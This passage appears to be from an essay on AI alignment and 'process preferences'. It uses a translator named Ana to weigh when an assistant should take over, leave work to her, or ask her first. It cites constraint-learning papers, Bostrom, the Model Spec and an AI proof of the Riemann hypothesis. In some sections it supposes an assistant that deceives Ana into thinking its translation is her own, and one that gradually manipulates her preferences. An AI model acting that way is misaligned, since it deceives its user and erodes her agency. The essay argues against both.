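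A preference can start by accident and still be worth respecting. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although one would expect about half to want the other gift. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become attached to their gifts, and that acting on such an attachment need not be irrational.

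It is harder to tell whether Ana's approval is independent of her habit, since people like to think they have spent their time well. One could tell her how the preference began. If she says she is glad the old assistant was so bad, there is little left to correct. If she is dismayed, her endorsement depended on not knowing. She might also keep the preference but resent its origin, for instance if she learned that the company made the assistant clumsy to sell her a translation course.

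Thoma's argument suggests another distinction. If Ana's desires in the second year left it open whether she should translate or delegate, then she made no mistake by translating out of habit. If she wanted her evenings much more than she wanted to translate, she lost several years of evenings to habit. She didn't get them back by later coming to love the work, but because she loves it, taking it away now would also be a loss.

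### When a mistake still hurts

Suppose a litigant feels humiliated because she believes the arbitrator ignored her documents, when in fact he read them twice. Her complaint fails the test of correct information, but her humiliation is real. Bostrom and Ord say that people's emotional reactions are among the consequences of a decision and have to count. They add that decision-makers may misjudge how strong those reactions will be, and cite evidence that people tend to overestimate how long such reactions last.

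Whether it is worth going against a mistaken preference can depend on how long the resulting upset lasts. Suppose Ana still wrongly thinks the assistant's prose is stilted, and each text she delegates saves her time worth 2 units. If the first text upsets her by 3 units and each later one by half as much as the one before, then after three texts the upset totals 5.25 units and the time saved is worth 6, so she is better off overall. If every text upsets her by 3 units, she loses 1 unit each time, even though she is wrong about the prose.

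Correcting her belief would be better than either, if she can be persuaded. If she stops minding once she has compared the two texts, the false belief was the only reason she minded. If she still minds, she may have blamed the prose because that was easier to defend than wanting to do the work herself.

The same applies to the litigant, who may feel better once she sees the arbitrator's notes on her documents. Another litigant, whose documents nobody opened, would feel the same relief if someone falsely told her that the arbitrator had read them, but she still would not have had the hearing she wanted.

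## What an AI system should do with process preferences

Ana's assistant has to decide how to handle her next text even if nobody ever works out whether her wish to translate is a value or a habit. It can translate the text, leave it to her, or ask her. The best choice depends on how likely the wish is to be a value, how bad each kind of mistake would be for her, and how far the assistant can trust her answer.

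### Take over, leave it or ask

On the earlier figures, with an hour worth 1 unit, Ana gains 2 units when the assistant takes over a text if she translates only out of habit, and loses 1.39 if doing the work is worth 3.39 to her. Let $q$ be the chance that her wish is a real value. Compared with leaving her alone, taking over gives her on average

$$2(1-q) - 1.39q = 2 - 3.39q,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is below 0.59.

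Now suppose that a question takes six minutes of her time, or 0.1 units, and that she answers it correctly. The assistant then does the job only when she gains from it, so asking is worth $2(1-q) - 0.1$. At $q = 0.59$, taking over is no better than leaving her alone, and asking is better than both by about 0.72 units. Asking is the best choice for any $q$ between about 0.07 and 0.95.

But her answer may carry the same bias as her behaviour, because someone who translates out of habit may also say out of habit that she would rather do it herself. The last column of the table assumes that half of the people with a mistaken preference would repeat the mistake when asked.

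| Chance that the wish is a value | Take over | Leave it | Ask, correct answers | Ask, biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.66 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| 59% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 90% | −1.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With biased answers, asking is better than taking over only if $q$ is above 0.46. Answers can also go wrong in the other direction, since "Shall I save you two hours?" might get a yes from someone who loves the work. At $q = 0.59$, the two errors do equal damage. If a share $e$ of habitual translators wrongly keep the work, and a share $f$ of those who love it wrongly give it away, asking is worth

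$$0.82\,(1 - e - f) - 0.1.$$

So a fairly unreliable answer is still worth six minutes, as long as $e$ and $f$ add up to less than about 0.88.

These calculations leave out one process preference. Ana may dislike the assistant taking over without asking, however she feels about translating. If that makes her 1 unit worse off, taking over is worthwhile only when $q$ is below 0.29. Asking first avoids this loss, and one answer may apply to many texts.

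The hard part is finding $q$. We can't infer it from Ana's record, because several explanations fit the record equally well. For the calculation, we also need to know what counts as a gain for Ana, and people disagree about that.

### Counting only well-being

On one view, a process matters only as far as it affects how well people's lives go. This view can explain why Ana's preference matters at all. If translating by hand makes her no happier and never will, it is hard to see whom the assistant harms by saving her two hours. The view still counts any satisfaction that employees get from being consulted. It also puts Ana's enjoyment on the same scale as other people's interests, and any system with more than one user will need such a scale.

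The main objection to counting only well-being is that it would let the assistant deceive Ana. Suppose the assistant learns which suggestions she tends to accept, and times them so well that she types out its translation in an hour, convinced that every word was her own idea. She gets the free time and the feeling of authorship, so if only well-being counts and she never finds out, nothing has gone wrong.

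A defender can reply, probably correctly, that such tricks are usually discovered and that people who couldn't trust their assistants would be worse off. But this makes the trick wrong only because it might be discovered, while Ana's complaint would be that she hadn't translated the text. People who refuse the experience machine could make the same complaint. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will say they are all mistaken, but a developer would need to be very sure of that theory before building it into a product.

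### Taking Ana at her word

An assistant that simply follows stated preferences needs no theory of anyone's biases. Ana can predict what it will do and correct it when it misunderstands her. This matters more for an AI system than for a human secretary, because a secretary's mistaken theory of Ana's biases affects only Ana, while a system with millions of users would apply the same mistaken theory to all of them.

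But what people say depends on how they are asked, as the van-route experiments showed, and a company that charges for each translated text has a reason to choose the wording that gets a yes. Many people will also never have stated a preference. The assistant needs a default for them, and a rule of following stated preferences doesn't provide one.

### Only preferences that pass the tests

People want some of their mistakes corrected, and Ana would presumably like to know that the assistant no longer writes stilted prose. This makes it attractive to respect only those preferences that survive correct information, rewording and the other tests. An assistant that never challenged a false belief would be a poor one.

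But the tests conflict, so someone has to decide which ones count. If the assistant decides, it can dismiss almost any inconvenient preference by finding a test that the preference fails. Ana might keep her wish after getting correct information and being offered a bonus for delegating, and the assistant could still dismiss it because she gives a different answer on Fridays.

A more modest version would let the assistant raise the matter with Ana after a failed test, but not overrule her. The assistant could show her the two translations side by side and let her choose. This gives up some benefit, because a few people will refuse to look, but it limits the damage from a bad test.

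### Norms for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should aim at something other than people's preferences. It criticises a group of views it calls *preferentist*: that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

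They object to matching one person's preferences partly because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a figure like 3.39 leaves out why Ana wants to translate. The figure also assumes that she is willing to trade authorship against hours at some rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward learning for narrow tasks and for contexts where people are willing to make such trades. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear what "matching" them means when Ana's preferences this year conflict with last year's.

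"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim for the ideal of a good assistant, while a system with a narrower job would follow the standards of that job.

Ana's office might agree on three rules. The assistant doesn't start a translator's text unless she asks, doesn't put anyone's name on its own work, and doesn't contact colleagues without permission. These rules protect Ana's wish to translate, and nobody has to find out whether that wish comes from love or habit. They also protect the colleague the assistant pestered about idioms, since his annoyance would never show up in Ana's ratings. A rule can also cover what the assistant would do if Ana objected, which a score for what actually happened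 can't capture.

The main difficulty is that norms themselves depend on preferences. Part of being a good assistant is finding out what someone wants, so an assistant that follows the norms of its role must still work out what Ana wants and whether to take it at face value. The people who negotiate the norms also have preferences and biases. For example, an office may keep a rule about first drafts only because it has always had one.

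Agreement can also go against a minority. If nine translators out of ten would like the assistant to draft everything, the office may adopt that rule, and Ana loses what she cares about even though the procedure was fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer agreement to adding up preferences partly because they want to respect individuals, and a rule could let each translator opt out. That seems the right amendment, but it makes the rule a default, so what the assistant does for Ana still depends on her own stated preference.

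### Preferences that the assistant shapes

Ana's preferences are harder to respect if the assistant changes them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help to form the preferences they serve. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. When Ana is tired in the evening, she may want to be done with the text but still think of herself as a translator who does her own work.

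Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. So if Ana has never given the matter much thought, the first few texts she delegates could have a large effect on what she prefers. Kanwal and Tran regard the question itself as an intervention in what she comes to prefer, so asking her doesn't avoid the problem.

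This is dangerous because a system that maximised the satisfaction of whatever preferences Ana had at each moment would have a reason to weaken her preference for translating. Suppose the assistant takes over against her wishes, and each time it does so, translating comes to matter 10% less to her. She loses 1.39 units on the first text. By the seventh, the two hours are worth more to her than the work. After thirteen texts, she has gained overall if each text is judged by what she wanted at the time, but has lost about 18 units if they are all judged by her original preference.

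Kanwal and Tran would have designers also control how preferences develop. People's values should stay coherent and grounded in good information, and people should endorse any changes on reflection, without manipulation. But endorsement is weak protection here, because if Ana no longer cares about translating, she may sincerely be glad of her free evenings. It would help to ask her beforehand which changes she would welcome, and to make sure she stays in practice so that she can go back to translating.

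Leaving Ana alone isn't neutral either, because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, any design makes some actions easier and others harder. An assistant that always waits for a request favours the habits she already has, and one that opens each file with a finished draft favours new ones. The advantage of waiting is that Ana can still easily change her mind, whereas someone who hasn't translated for five years may find that she no longer can.

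### Rewards, constraints and questions

To protect Ana's wish, a designer could add a term to the reward, such as 3.39 points for each text she translates. The assistant could then make trade-offs, so it would take over a text twice as long. But a wrong figure would distort every trade-off. The term also rewards the assistant for finding Ana more texts or dividing one text into ten.

A constraint avoids that incentive because it rules something out instead of rewarding more of something. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, 2020) shows how a program can infer constraints from behaviour. The program is given the person's goal and looks for rules that would explain why the person didn't pursue it in some of the more obvious ways.

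1. The program predicts how often someone without constraints would follow each trajectory, with better trajectories more likely.
2. It considers forbidding a group of trajectories that the person never followed. If their total probability was $m$, each remaining trajectory becomes more likely by a factor of $1/(1-m)$.
3. It adds the constraint with the largest $m$, then repeats until another constraint would improve the fit too little.

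A human secretary might be able to save time by signing letters in Ana's name. The program predicts that a secretary who cared only about time would sign in 30% of jobs, but this one did 20 jobs and never signed. That record is $(1/0.7)^{20}$, or about 1,250, times more probable if the secretary follows a rule against signing than if they care only about time. If the program had predicted signing in only 1% of jobs, the factor would be 1.2, and the record would be hardly any evidence of a rule.

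This design suits things that Ana would refuse whatever she got in return, such as a false signature. It is less suited to her wish to translate texts herself, because she delegates a fifth of them, and a strict rule against delegating would contradict that record. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, a later paper by Ashish Gaurav and colleagues, presents a method that allows some violations as long as their average stays below a limit.

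Another problem is that a rule against everything the person never did would fit the record extremely well. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Konwoo Kim et al., 2023) addresses this by combining demonstrations of different tasks, since a person who avoids something in one task may do it in another. But combining tasks can't show that the person cares about the rule, since the secretary may never have signed because nobody had told him that he could.

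Asking people questions can fill gaps in the record, though people get tired of answering. Each of the three designs works best on a different part of the problem. A constraint can stop the assistant from taking over unasked, a question makes sense when something important changes, and a learned reward is good enough for small matters, such as which texts to offer to handle.

### If machines could do everything

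Some of Ana's reasons for translating, such as staying fluent, depend on what machines can't yet do for her. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a world in which technology has made human effort unnecessary for every practical purpose. This would affect leisure as well as jobs. For example, people who exercise to stay fit wouldn't need to if a pill worked as well.

People would still have activities they value for their own sake, goals they set themselves, as players do in a game, and tasks that someone else wants a particular person to do. For example, Ana's friend may want a letter written by Ana, which a machine can't supply. Non-instrumental process preferences would provide many of the remaining reasons to do anything, and a system that counted only end results would have no reason to leave people any work.

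Self-imposed goals may not be enough. A climber might enjoy the mountain less if a helicopter were always waiting to lift her to the top. But people still play chess, even though they could get better moves from a phone.

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a very capable AI should help people. He compared the problem with law. Judges who follow precedent will decide some cases less well than they could, but people can plan their lives around predictable rules. An AI that kept adjusting everyone's circumstances to get the best result would leave people little control over their own lives. Yudkowsky suggested improving the background conditions of life and then letting people make their own way within them.

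For Ana, this would mean a better dictionary and a rule that the assistant waits for her request, instead of deciding each morning whether to step in. The rule will sometimes leave her with a task she would have gladly handed over. It also leaves open which problems belong to the background. Nearly everyone would want an AI to eliminate smallpox, but fewer would want it to eliminate the risk of failing an exam.

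### When other people pay

Ana herself bears most of the burden of her preference. Suppose instead that medical researchers want people, not machines, to discover the cure for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year. An AI could find it in one year, and the researchers would need three. About 20,000 more people would die if the AI left the discovery to the researchers.

The researchers' wish may pass every test of a genuine value and still have to give way, because the patients never agreed to bear the delay it causes. Following everyone's stated preferences would not settle the conflict, since the patients state the opposite preference. Negotiated norms do better, provided that patients take part in the negotiation. Those norms would still allow some delays. Patients have reason to want careful trials, and a patient who insists on hearing the options from a human doctor mainly delays her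 own care.

Researchers could also get part of what they want by releasing the cure at once and finding out afterwards why it works. Mathematicians are now discussing a similar arrangement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that it is correct. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) notes that no human has read the whole proof and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

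De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with the recent AI results. They argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. On that definition, the Lean code establishes the theorem without being a proof of it. Sen similarly adds the process to the description of the outcome, but De Toffoli and Duede mostly add another result, since a readable proof that gave people insight would meet their standard even if a machine had written it.

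Mathematicians who object may therefore want different things. If Claude produced a clear fifty-page version tomorrow, it would satisfy those who wanted to understand the theorem, but not those who wanted people to have discovered it. The mathematician Terence Tao seems to want both to some degree. McBurnett quotes him as saying that there was "something romantic" about the heroic age of mathematics and that "some things are being lost". But Tao proposes that mathematicians care less about being first and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining them, refereeing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. People can do all of this after a machine has finished, so it delays nobody.

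It doesn't help anyone who hoped to be first. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a mathematician who had worked on the problem for more than a decade and felt forced to release his own attempt early. He was Alessandro Maria Masullo, who says his 940-page manuscript is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Masullo can still finish it, and a proof that people can read would be valuable. But Anthropic could have kept the race open only by hiding a correct proof from everyone else. Ana's wish can be respected without withholding anything from others, because she can translate her text whatever other translators do.

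Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental work. If so, reserving problems for people will mean an increasingly long wait compared with letting a machine solve them. That wait may often be acceptable in pure mathematics, but it rarely will be in medicine.

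### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have to turn their views on these questions into instructions. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

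OpenAI's revised Model Spec addresses the difference between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should still consider how a person might respond to relevant information or more time to think. In one of OpenAI's examples, a person might regret sending an angry email. In another, a choice that seems harder at the time better serves someone's deeper commitments. The model can raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of the person's eventual decision as a decision already made.

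This is close to following stated preferences and using the tests only to start a conversation. Under these rules, an assistant could tell Ana that its own prose has improved, but should then let her keep translating. It would also have reason not to trick her into thinking its translation is her own, since honesty is another of the five values.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also protects legitimate processes in society, committing the company not to let its models be used for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves these red lines unchanged. They apply even where the results might be good, so they protect some processes more firmly than a term in a reward, which good results could outweigh.

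Ana's own wish has weaker protection because OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. A company that sells translation software could therefore tell the model to draft every text as soon as it arrives. In the 2025 version, OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose business, but that may do little to protect Ana if her employer chooses the software.

The Spec differs from the proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in who makes the rules. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants more people to be able to understand and help shape AI, and it invites public comment on the Spec. But OpenAI writes the text and sets the boundaries itself, so users can comment on the norms for the assistant's role but not negotiate them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose they should.

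Mowshowitz says Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue than OpenAI's rules of action do. With rules, someone like Ana can look one up and complain when the assistant breaks it, but there may be no rule for her case. An assistant with good judgement could handle cases that no rule covers, but she would find it harder to predict when it will step in.
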